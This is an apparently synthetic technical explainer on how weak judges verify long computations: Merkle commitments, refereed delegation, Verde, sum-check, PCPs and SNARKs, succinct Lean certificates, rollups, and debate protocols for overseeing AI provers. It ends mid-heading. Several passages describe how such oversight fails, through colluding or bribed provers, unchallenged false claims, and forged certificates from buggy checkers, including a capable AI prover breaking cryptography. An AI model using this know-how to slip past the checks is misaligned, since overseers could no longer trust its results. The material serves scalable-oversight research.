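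When the transcript is long but A can write it, A can commit to it with a cryptographic hash function instead of sending it all. Such a function turns data of any length into a short string, for instance of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. To commit to four blocks of data, A hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results together. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and A has to send only the final hash, called the root.

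If the judge later asks for block 3, A sends the block, the hash of block 4 and the joint hash of blocks 1 and 2. The judge recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root A sent at the start. For a transcript of 2⁴⁰ blocks, A has to send 40 hashes (1,280 bytes) with the block.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a weak client can use such commitments to outsource work to servers it doesn't trust. The client gives the same program to several servers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If two servers disagree, each commits to a Merkle tree of its successive states, and the client asks both for the two hashes below the root. The first disagreement is in the left half if the left-hand hashes differ, and in the right half otherwise. The client repeats this down the tree until it finds the first state on which the servers differ.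 It then runs the single step that leads to that state from the previous one, on which they agree.

The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as one server is honest. The method works for any computation a server can carry out efficiently and takes a number of rounds proportional to log T. A prototype called Quin applied it to ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. The client finds the first disagreement by comparing hashes, so neither server chooses what to dispute, unlike in a debate. Blockchains use a similar procedure called optimistic verification, as *Game of Coding* (2026) explains.

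*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) also splits each state into blocks and gives them their own tree, so the client never has to read a whole state. The client's work is then proportional to log S + log T, where S is the size of a state and T is the number of steps. With 2⁴⁰ steps and 8 gigabytes of memory, the combined tree has at most about 76 levels. But each server does more work than the computation requires, by a factor proportional to log S.

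If exchanging messages is slow, the client can also use fewer rounds with longer messages. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) shows that r rounds are enough for a circuit of depth d if the parties exchange about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the circuit's size. If d is a million, d^(1/r) is a million for one round, a thousand for two and a hundred for three. The protocol has a small probability of error.

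### Verde: disputes about neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to neural networks. A client hires two or more companies to train or run a model and, if their results differ, has to decide which to trust. The state of a large model takes many gigabytes, and even a single training step is too much for a weak referee to compute, so the procedure has two phases.

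In the first phase, the referee finds the training step at which the two providers' results first diverged. During training, each provider saves the model's state at N checkpoints and sends the referee only the hashes of those states. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. Both providers then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving N more closely spaced checkpoints, and the referee compares hashes again. This repeats until one training step remains.

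With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns take less than 6% of the original computation. Storing the checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes for Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With 100 checkpoints, the reruns fall to about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues send up to a hundred short hashes at once instead of using plain bisection, because this is quicker than going through many rounds.

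In the second phase, the referee looks inside that step, which consists of a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. Each provider describes every operation by its type, its connections and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first description that differs, and what it does next depends on the difference:

- If the type of operation or its connections differ, the referee compares both descriptions with the model the client ordered.
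- If an input differs, the referee traces where it came from. A provider that took it from the starting checkpoint must show that its hash belongs to the checkpoint's Merkle tree, which only an honest provider can do. If the input came from an earlier operation, both providers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee looks it up.
- If the inputs agree but an output differs, the referee has to carry out the operation, or split it further.

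Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Each checkpoint hash in the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree of the operation descriptions used in the second, so a provider can't change its account of the computation between the phases.

All this assumes that honest providers get identical results, but with neural networks they often don't. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums between many processors, and different chips split them differently, so two honest providers could end up in a dispute.

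To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations wherever it affects the result. In a matrix multiplication, for example, a chip can compute the entries of the result in any order, but it has to add up the terms of each entry one after another, which leaves some of its processors idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps takes than standard software on several Nvidia chips, using Llama models and DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters.

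| Model and task | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, running | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama-1B, running | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama-1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama-8B, running | – | – | 98% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

Since at least two providers have to do the work, training Llama-1B takes about 3.3 times as much computation as an ordinary run on the 40-gigabyte A100, and about 9.5 times as much on the T4. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of the same work would take 10,000 times as much or more.

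The paper's introduction gives RepOps an overhead below 30% for large matrix multiplications, but the detailed results show about 35% on a T4 chip and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. The benchmarks measure RepOps, not the time a complete dispute takes. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, while companies train large models on many chips at once and often at lower precision.

A proof checker avoids most of this overhead. Its kernel manipulates symbols and whole numbers, so it has no rounding errors, and two honest parties running the same version should get the same verdict. To compare intermediate states, they would also have to agree on details such as the order in which the kernel unfolds definitions.

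### Which proofs are long enough

Few formal proofs are long enough for a judge to need this help. The largest known ones come from SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are divided into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Their proof was about 200 terabytes. Heule later produced a proof of 2 petabytes, ten times as large, that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours gives some a, b and a + b the same colour. Reading that proof at one gigabyte per second takes 23 days.

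In both cases, researchers checked the whole proof by spreading the work over many processors. An exact checker can therefore handle even proofs of this size, though not on one person's laptop. Cross-examination would help someone with only a laptop, since 54 bits are enough to identify any bit in a 2-petabyte file. But one full check by an organisation that everyone trusts settles the matter permanently, and may be simpler to arrange than a dispute. An opponent is more useful when nobody trusts the people who can run a full check, or when checks that need this much computation come up often.

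The proof's format also affects how easily a judge can check a disputed line. Some formats for SAT proofs list the earlier lines from which each new line follows, so the judge can usually check a disputed line using only those lines. Without such a list, the judge might have to search all the earlier lines.

### How the method fails

These protocols reduce the judge's work by leaving the long computation to the parties, so at least one honest party has to carry it out. If B lacks the compute to rerun a check of a trillion steps, it can't reliably tell which half is wrong. If every provider in *Verde* is dishonest, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts that provider's wrong result. When a judge has to evaluate an argument in ordinary language, even a capable opponent may know that the argument contains an error without being able to locate it.

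Honest parties can also make the same mistake. Walfish and Blumberg (2013), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, point out that repeating a computation on several machines helps only if their failures are unrelated, but cloud providers often use very similar hardware and software. Repetition also can't correct a program whose logic is wrong. Two servers that run the same faulty kernel will accept the same invalid proof, so no dispute arises.

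*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how much a judge gains by assuming that one party is honest. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, and each test of a prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two competing provers report the results of many experiments. If they disagree about any of them, the researcher repeats one of the disputed experiments and then believes everything else reported by the prover who was right about it, so one experiment can replace many. But if the provers lied about different experiments, the researcher would catch one and then believe the other.

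Everyone must also agree on what counts as a correct step. If two honest parties use different versions of a kernel, one may accept a step that the other rejects, and the referee will treat an honest party as a liar. Irving and colleagues note that their bisection protocol works only for deterministic simulations, in which each state determines the next. If a step involves a random choice, both sides have to use the same random numbers.

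The prime-counting example shows why A must commit to its answers. Suppose A could revise its split after hearing B's choice. It first claims 98 primes in the lower half and 75 in the upper. When B disputes the lower half, A changes its claim to 97 and 76 and defends the 97, which is correct. A can do this in every round, so the false count is always in the half B did not choose. Merkle trees prevent such revisions unless A can find two transcripts with the same root. With a good 256-bit hash function, a party that computed 2⁸⁰ hashes would have less than a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of finding two inputs with the same hash.

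B also needs a reason to check, because in these protocols a claim stands unless someone disputes it, whereas a judge who reads a whole proof rejects any claim that A hasn't proved. In the debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the user of a trained system trusts A's output as long as B raises no objection. If B is lazy, or A has bribed it, the judge will record 173 primes without testing any numbers.

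Kong and colleagues use payments to give both parties that reason. Suppose a computation costs each provider 5 to run. The client pays each provider 10 if their answers match. If the answers differ, the client settles the dispute and pays 100 to a provider who wins and nothing to one who loses. Two providers could agree to submit the same invented answer and earn 10 each without doing the work. But either could break the agreement, run the computation and win the dispute, for a profit of 95.

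Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium. The client then only has to compare two answers. The providers may talk to each other, but they must not be able to make a binding agreement to share the money. In this example, two providers with the same owner would earn more by staging a dispute, which pays 100, than by agreeing, which pays 20.

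Rewarding only successful challenges works less well. Kong and colleagues report that in TrueBit, a blockchain system of this kind, providers do best by occasionally skipping the work and submitting a random answer. This is probably because challengers would earn nothing if nobody cheated, so they would stop looking for errors, and cheating would become profitable again.

An unchallenged error could badly damage a mathematical library. If A falsely claims that the kernel accepted a proof of some statement, and that statement contradicts the rest of the library, anyone can use it to prove anything. Mathematicians can limit the damage by entering a result that nobody has fully checked as an axiom instead of a theorem. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, so readers could see which later theorems depend on that result.

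## Replacing the opponent with random checks on one prover

Debate and refereed delegation spare the judge a long check by having a second party repeat it, but they fail if neither party is honest. A judge that can toss coins can instead question a single untrusted prover, using random questions designed to catch a false claim almost every time.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. The judge runs in polynomial time and may err with small probability, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so a judge with one prover can settle exactly the questions it could settle with two debaters.

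Unlike debate, Shamir's theorem requires the judge to have the code of whatever it checks, because the protocol rewrites that code as polynomials. A proof checker meets this condition because its rules are public.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

Let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then "p and q" becomes pq, "not p" becomes 1 − p, and "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals p + q − pq. These polynomials match the logic when the inputs are 0 or 1. They also have values at inputs with no logical meaning, such as 5, and the judge will test the prover at inputs like these.

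"For every y" becomes a product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a z" becomes a sum. The three-move game from the section on lines of play had the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ≠ z).

Here "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "y differs from z" becomes y + z − 2yz. Adding the values of the second expression at z = 0 and z = 1 gives y + (1 − y) = 1, which leaves x + y − xy. This equals x when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, so the product of the two values is x. Adding the values at x = 0 and x = 1 gives 0 + 1 = 1, which isn't zero, so A can force a win.

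The claim that a checker accepts a particular proof also translates into a formula, with variables for the contents of the checker's memory. Each "for every" in a long formula can double the degree of the polynomial, so the proof that IP = PSPACE includes extra steps to keep the degree low.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the central part of the method, the sum-check protocol. It lets a judge confirm the sum of a polynomial's values over all 0/1 inputs without adding them up.

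Let g(x, y) = xy + x + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. A judge could easily add these four numbers, but a polynomial in 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ inputs made of 0s and 1s.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 7. It adds the values for y only and leaves x open, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X + 2. The judge confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 17, a claim about a sum with one variable fewer. The next table follows this prover and a dishonest one that claims the sum is 8.

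| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Prover claims a sum | 7 | 8 |
| Prover sends a polynomial in X | 3X + 2 | 4X + 2 |
| Judge adds its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Judge draws X = 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Prover sends a polynomial in Y | 5Y + 6 | 10Y + 6 |
| Judge adds its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| Judge draws Y = 9 | 51 | 96 |
| Judge calculates g(5, 9) = 51 | accepts | rejects |

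The judge accepts only polynomials of the form aX + b, since g has degree 1 in each variable. Modulo a prime, two different polynomials of this form have the same value at no more than one point. The values of the true polynomial, 3X + 2, at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so a prover who claims 8 has to send a different one. The polynomial 4X + 2 agrees with the true one only at X = 0. If the judge had drawn 0, the prover could have told the truth from then on and passed. With any other draw, the prover must defend another false sum in the second round, and again has at most one chance in 101 of a draw that lets it pass. A false sum therefore passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

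For a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each, checked modulo a prime p, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most nd/p. A larger prime therefore makes the protocol safer, with little extra computation. The bound holds for any prover strategy because it depends only on how many points two different polynomials can agree at.

Random checks worked much less well in the 30-digit game from the same earlier section, where a B that chose digits at random almost never exposed A's false claim that the digits must include a 1. Written as a sum, the claim is that (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…(1 − y₃₀) adds up to 0 over all choices of digits. The true sum is 1, because choosing 30 zeros contributes 1 and every other choice contributes 0. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance that sum-check misses the false claim is at most about 1 in 77 million billion. A random opponent has to hit the one play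 that refutes A, but in sum-check that play changes the polynomial at almost every point the judge might draw.

### Provers that can do the work

The prover in Shamir's theorem may have to add up exponentially many numbers, which no real system can do. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the judge in roughly the time it takes to read the question. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

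Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built such a protocol for circuits. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and sum-check repeatedly turns a claim about one layer of gates into a claim about the layer below, until the judge can check the last claim against the input. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of rounds and part of the judge's work grow in proportion to the circuit's depth, apart from logarithmic factors. A circuit with a trillion gates in 40 layers is easy to check this way. But a kernel that takes a trillion steps in sequence gives a circuit about a trillion layers deep, so the judge would save no work. Later protocols cover deep computations that use little memory, but a kernel working on a large library may need a lot of memory.

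### Reading a few bits of a proof

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) uses randomness in another way. The prover writes the whole proof in a special, redundant encoding, and the judge reads a few bits at random positions. Any attempt to encode a proof of a false claim contains errors in so many places that a few random bits are likely to reveal one. In an ordinary proof, only one line in a million might be wrong, and a judge who read ten random lines would miss it 99.999% of the time.

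According to the PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the 1990s, every question in NP has proofs of polynomial length that a judge can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The theorem therefore covers Lean proofs within a length limit. If each check misses a false claim at most half the time, 40 independent checks miss it less than once in a trillion. Cross-examination needs an opponent who knows which step is wrong, but these checks don't, because of how the proof is encoded.

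But the prover must not be able to change the proof after it learns which bits the judge wants. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this by having the prover first commit to the encoded proof with a Merkle tree, as in refereed delegation. Micali then removed the need for conversation by letting a hash of the tree's root determine which bits the judge checks. The prover can therefore work out the judge's questions by itself and put the whole exchange into one short string that anyone can check later.

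Modern descendants of this idea are called SNARKs, or succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) defines them as cryptographic proof systems that let a prover convince a verifier that a computation was correct without the verifier repeating it.

Proofs that rely on a Merkle tree have weaker soundness than sum-check. Sum-check's bound of 2/101 is unconditional, or statistical, because it applies to every possible prover. A Merkle tree's soundness is only computational, because it protects the judge only from provers that can't find two inputs with the same hash. Without an interactive judge, a dishonest prover can also try one root after another in private until the positions to be checked suit it. An error of one in a trillion is then far too high, because a prover can feasibly make a trillion attempts, so designers aim for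 an error nearer 2⁻¹²⁸.

The difference could matter to a judge who is worried about a very capable AI system, because a prover good enough at mathematics to need supervision may also be good at attacking cryptography. The assumption has a good record, since nobody has found a collision in SHA-256, a hash function that researchers have studied for more than twenty years, but that record covers only human attackers and the computers they had.

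### Succinct proofs that Lean accepted a proof

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University presented zkPi, the first system to produce succinct proofs for Lean, in 2024. It later won a competition run by the US National Security Agency, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. The system was meant for secrecy as much as for speed. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the judge that a valid Lean proof exists but reveals nothing else about it. A company could use one to show that its secret software is correct without publishing a readable proof, which would give away how the software works.

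Laufer and colleagues designed a circuit by hand that covers some, but not all, of Lean's rules. In *microLean and macroLean*, a project report from a course at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to avoid designing a circuit by hand. One, microLean, is a small checker they wrote in a language made for zero-knowledge proofs. It handles only a simplified version of Lean, so they couldn't automatically translate real Lean proofs into it, and it ran out of resources on a proof that √2 is irrational.

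For macroLean, Wang and colleagues ran an existing checker for all of Lean, written in Rust, almost unchanged inside SP1. SP1 is a zkVM, a simulated processor that produces a succinct proof that it ran a given program correctly. The user can keep this proof, which is a few megabytes, or have the software compress it into a zero-knowledge proof of about 4 kilobytes. They timed both on three very simple theorems.

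| | ¬¬¬A → ¬A | n + 0 = 0 + n | n + m = m + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check in Lean | 1.2 ms | 2.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Producing the large certificate | 11.9 s | 104.7 s | 120.3 s |
| Size of the large certificate | 2.7 MB | 4.2 MB | 5.6 MB |
| Checking the large certificate | 58 ms | 151 ms | 135 ms |
| Producing the compressed certificate | 909 s | 1,144 s | 957 s |
| Size of the compressed certificate | 4.05 KB | 4.04 KB | 4.05 KB |
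| Checking the compressed certificate | 292 ms | 274 ms | 276 ms |

For these theorems, the certificates don't save the judge any time. Checking the compressed one took 100 to 250 times as long as running Lean. But the time to check it hardly depends on the theorem, because the last stage always uses the same circuit. It would save the judge time once a direct check takes more than about 0.3 seconds, as it would for any large development.

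The prover's computing time is the bigger obstacle. For n + m = m + n, even the large certificate took about 46,000 times as long to produce as the direct check took to run. If that ratio held for longer proofs, producing a certificate for a proof that Lean checks in an hour would take the same machine more than five years, although graphics chips and many machines working in parallel would shorten the wait. Such a certificate would reduce total computing time only if more than 46,000 people would otherwise have run the check themselves. The ratio comes from tiny theorems on one set-up, and a better design could lower it a lot.

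*Ix*, another project for Lean, is much more ambitious. Its developers say a certificate of about one kilobyte, checkable in under 100 milliseconds, could cover all of Mathlib, which has roughly 2 million lines. The certificate's size and checking time are design goals, not measurements.

A certificate also has to identify what it certifies. Otherwise a dishonest prover could run the checker on a theorem it can prove and present the result as a proof of a different one. A macroLean certificate includes a hash of the checker's code, a hash of the input and a commitment to the theorem's statement. The judge still has to compare these with the intended checker and statement.

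The certificate is also only as reliable as the program it covers. Wang and colleagues recount how Google announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm. The cryptography worked as intended, but the program that checked the algorithm had bugs. The security company Trail of Bits exploited them to produce a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm, which it did not have.

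The proof system can also have bugs. In October 2025 Succinct, the company that makes SP1, announced a joint project to verify the core parts of a new version, SP1 Hypercube, in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that this work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. The system as a whole could still have a bug.

Researchers are extending such verification piece by piece. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies the sum-check protocol, and *ArkLib* is a growing Lean library of verified components for building SNARKs. An exact checker can thus confirm the mathematics behind the certificates that let others avoid running the checker. Someone still has to run it in full on the proofs of that mathematics, but only once.

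### Blockchain rollups: waiting for a challenge or paying for a proof

Blockchain developers have had to choose between an opponent and a succinct proof for systems that hold real money. Ethereum is slow because every computer that maintains it repeats every transaction. A rollup carries out transactions elsewhere and reports only the results to Ethereum, which acts as a weak judge of a long computation with exact rules.

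With an optimistic rollup, Ethereum accepts the reported result unless somebody challenges it within a set period, typically about a week. A challenge leads to a bisection of the kind described in the previous section. A validity rollup, often called a ZK rollup, sends a succinct proof with each result, and Ethereum accepts the result once it has checked the proof.

| | Optimistic rollup | Validity rollup |
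|---|---|---|
| Delay before a result is final | about a week | the time it takes to produce and check a proof |
| Cost when everyone is honest | repeating the computation | producing a proof for every batch |
| Who or what must be reliable | at least one challenger who is watching and can get a message through | the cryptography, the program and sometimes a set-up ceremony |
| How a false result gets through | nobody challenges it in time | a bug or a broken assumption lets someone forge a proof |

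Checking a proof on Ethereum costs a fee measured in gas, a unit of computing work. *zkVM exploration*, a post on the forum of the Anoma blockchain project, gives figures for two SP1 proof formats. A Groth16 proof is about 260 bytes and costs about 270,000 gas to check, while a PLONK proof is about 868 bytes and costs about 300,000 gas. A simple payment has traditionally cost 21,000 gas, so the checks cost about as much as 13 and 14 payments, respectively. A rollup can spread the cost of a check over all the transactions in a batch.

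Producing the proofs has become much faster. In November 2025, Succinct reported that 16 graphics processors could prove Ethereum's blocks in real time, keeping up with a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure the running costs of a rollup.

Succinct proofs don't always remove the need for an honest party. Groth16 depends on public parameters that a group of people generate from secret random numbers. They could forge proofs if they all kept their secrets and pooled them, so at least one of them must destroy theirs. Groth16 needs this honest participant only when the parameters are generated, whereas an optimistic rollup needs an honest party every week.

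During an optimistic rollup's waiting period, anyone who notices a wrong result can still stop it, as long as the dispute procedure itself works. Succinct proofs have no such period, so if a bug like those in Google's program let someone certify a false balance, Ethereum would accept it at once, and an observer who saw the error could not stop it.

For a library of formal proofs, a week's delay would usually be harmless, and rerunning the kernel takes far less computation than producing a succinct proof. Challenges therefore look like the better choice as long as some independent group reliably reruns the checks. A succinct proof makes more sense when many people with weak computers need an answer immediately, or when the formal proof has to stay secret.

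### When the judge has to ask someone

Everything so far relied on having the checker's code. Suppose that part of the check requires asking a person, a laboratory or a search engine. Complexity theorists model such a source as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings can't be inspected. A result relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle.

The sum-check example above shows why IP = PSPACE does not relativise. At the end, the judge had to calculate g(5, 9). If g includes an oracle, the judge has to query it on the input (5, 9), but the oracle accepts only inputs made of zeros and ones. Similarly, a lawyer can say whether a contract is acceptable with the first optional clause and without the second, but not whether it is acceptable with the first clause 5 times over and the second 9 times, in the sense the polynomial requires. Even if the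 lawyer answered, the answer would have to lie on the same low-degree polynomial as all their other answers, and it almost certainly wouldn't. Theorists have proved that, with a random oracle, one prover falls short of PSPACE with probability one.

A competing prover solves the problem. In a debate, B picks its moves from the ones the game allows, so the judge only asks the oracle ordinary questions. The proof that debate decides exactly the questions in PSPACE works the same way with any oracle. Similar pairs of results exist for two larger classes, NEXP and RE. RE contains the questions for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes", such as whether a statement has a Lean proof of any length.

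| Class | What the judge needs without an oracle | What the judge needs with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover, possibly malicious | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two provers, possibly colluding, who can't communicate | two competing provers, each of whom the others can question as an oracle |
| RE | two provers, possibly colluding, who share entangled quantum particles | two competing provers who can point to places in a memory of unlimited size |

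The NEXP entry with an oracle is cross-examination. The RE entries are only of theoretical interest, since no real prover has unlimited memory. In each row, the protocols without an oracle turn the question into polynomials or something similar. The protocols with an oracle can't use that step, and competition makes up for it.

Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at AISI considers relativisation a requirement for any interactive proof that is to matter for AI safety. The reasoning is that human judges look like oracles, because nobody can write a person down as a circuit. The requirement is a rule of thumb for such messy settings. When a stronger verifier is available, as in the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, the judge can use other techniques. A kernel is such a verifier, so the relativisation argument for a second prover doesn't apply to whether a kernel accepts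 a proof, however long the check takes.

### Spot checks in place of an opponent

Chen and colleagues asked whether one prover might still be enough for computations that do consult an oracle. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that, in general, one is not enough. Suppose a prover claims that a molecule passes 1,000 laboratory tests when it fails one. A judge who repeats ten tests at random catches the false claim 1% of the time. Because the tests follow no pattern, no encoding can spread the failure over many of them, so the judge has to repeat nearly all 1,000 to be safe. The 2025 proof rules out any protocol that greatly shortens the judge's work in every such case, even one with only computational soundness. In a debate, an honest opponent names the failed test and the judge repeats only that one.

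The example is hard because a single answer decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one error can change everything that follows, so Chen and colleagues count only the answers that somebody falsified directly.

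Their simplest protocol has three steps:

- The prover carries out the computation and commits to all the questions and answers with a Merkle tree.
- It gives a succinct proof that the computation accepts if those answers are right. This part doesn't involve the oracle, so the polynomial methods work.
- The judge draws 2/ε positions at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

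If ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the judge has about a 13% chance of missing all of them. With 600 questions, that chance falls to about 0.2%. If at most 1% are false, robustness guarantees that the result is still right.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols with unconditional soundness, which require more work from the judge. In the next table, ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle, D is the depth of the circuit, n is the length of the input, and d is the number of stages if later questions depend on earlier answers. The entries leave out logarithmic factors and the extra work of reducing the error further.

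| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one stage | any prover | 1/ε | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, d stages | any prover | d/ε | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, any number of stages | provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε | a fixed number | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with realistic computing power | 1 | log n | n |

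The last row covers an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial, so the computation need not be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks the oracle the question that the first polynomial gives there, and compares the oracle's answer with the value of the second polynomial. If the prover lied about any answer, the two differ at almost every point, as in sum-check.

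Chen and colleagues point out that any database, even the web, can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. Someone the judge trusts would have to compute it, which for the web would be a huge task. Nobody knows how to extend a person's judgement this way.

Robustness sounds more realistic for human judges. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to make this precise, and simple majority voting does not seem to be enough. Suppose the result depends on each of 1,000 questions, and five people answer each one. A dishonest prover can flip the result by falsifying three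 answers to the same question. The computation then tolerates only two false answers out of 5,000, so ε is 0.04%, and the judge would have to draw 5,000 positions, as many as there are answers.

Whether a task is robust depends on how it combines the answers. The average of many ratings is robust unless it lies close to the pass mark. The claim "Every clause of this contract is acceptable" is not robust, and neither is a proof in which each step depends on somebody's judgement, since one bad step invalidates the proof. With a kernel, the judge can avoid this problem by using a PCP, which spreads the effect of a bad step over the whole encoding. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice, and they list finding realistic tasks that are robust enough as a next step.

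### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose another method that needs only one prover. Each time the oracle answers a question, it adds a digital signature to the question and answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. An ordinary program with public code does the checking, so a succinct proof can cover the entire computation, with a signature check wherever the judge would otherwise have to ask the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation with an oracle, provided that secure hash functions exist. The computation doesn't have to be robust and no honest opponent is needed, but the judge has to trust the signer. The signer might be a doctor, a laboratory or a piece of secure hardware.

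Their main interest is privacy. In one example, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a doctor would agree, but should not see the records. They show that without signatures, no protocol can guarantee this for all such computations, even if the judge may run for as long as the full check takes.

The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones that the judge can look up one entry at a time. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and wants to keep secret which row it is. A dishonest prover could pick any row, claim it is all zeros, and otherwise act as an honest prover would. The judge can tell the difference only by looking up an entry in that row, which requires knowing which row it is, so a protocol that catches the dishonest prover also reveals the honest prover's secret.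 The same holds for debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the argument about the table applies again.

Formal proofs are easier to keep secret because the kernel can check them without querying anyone. This lets zkPi and macroLean hide a proof from the judge completely.

Signatures save less of a human expert's time than the protocol of Chen and colleagues does. In that protocol, the prover can predict what the expert would say, and the expert has to answer only the few hundred questions that the judge draws. With signatures, the expert has to answer and sign every question in the computation. If an AI system's work rests on 10,000 medical judgements, a doctor has to make all 10,000.

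## Judges that can err or cannot be written down

A kernel can confirm that a statistical calculation follows from its data, but not that the studies behind the data were sound. To check a step like that, the judge has to ask a person, take a measurement or run a trained model. The same question may get different answers at different times, and some answers will be wrong. When the judge relies on such an oracle, random checks on a single prover are not enough in general, so an opponent helps more than it does with a kernel.

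### Debating what people would say

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed a version of their debate protocol for such cases. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Raters may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the oracle answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for that question. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, the oracle says "yes" with probability 3/4, independently each time it is asked.

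The outcome of the whole analysis is then random too. A claims that it would come out as "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. They go through the analysis one step at a time:

1. A states the probability p̂ that the step gives a "yes".
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so the result is random as long as one of them follows the rules.
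3. If the result is at most p̂, they record a "yes". Otherwise they record a "no".
4. B may stop the debate and object to p̂. The judge then puts that one question to many raters. A wins if the share who say "yes" is close to p̂, and B wins if it isn't.

If B never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

Suppose A says that 75% of raters would call a study flawed, and B objects. The judge asks 120 raters, and 66 of them (55%) say it is flawed. B wins, because the result would usually fall within about eight points of 75% if A's figure were right. Raters answer only the disputed question, and A and B have to predict what raters would say about the others.

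### Why small errors matter

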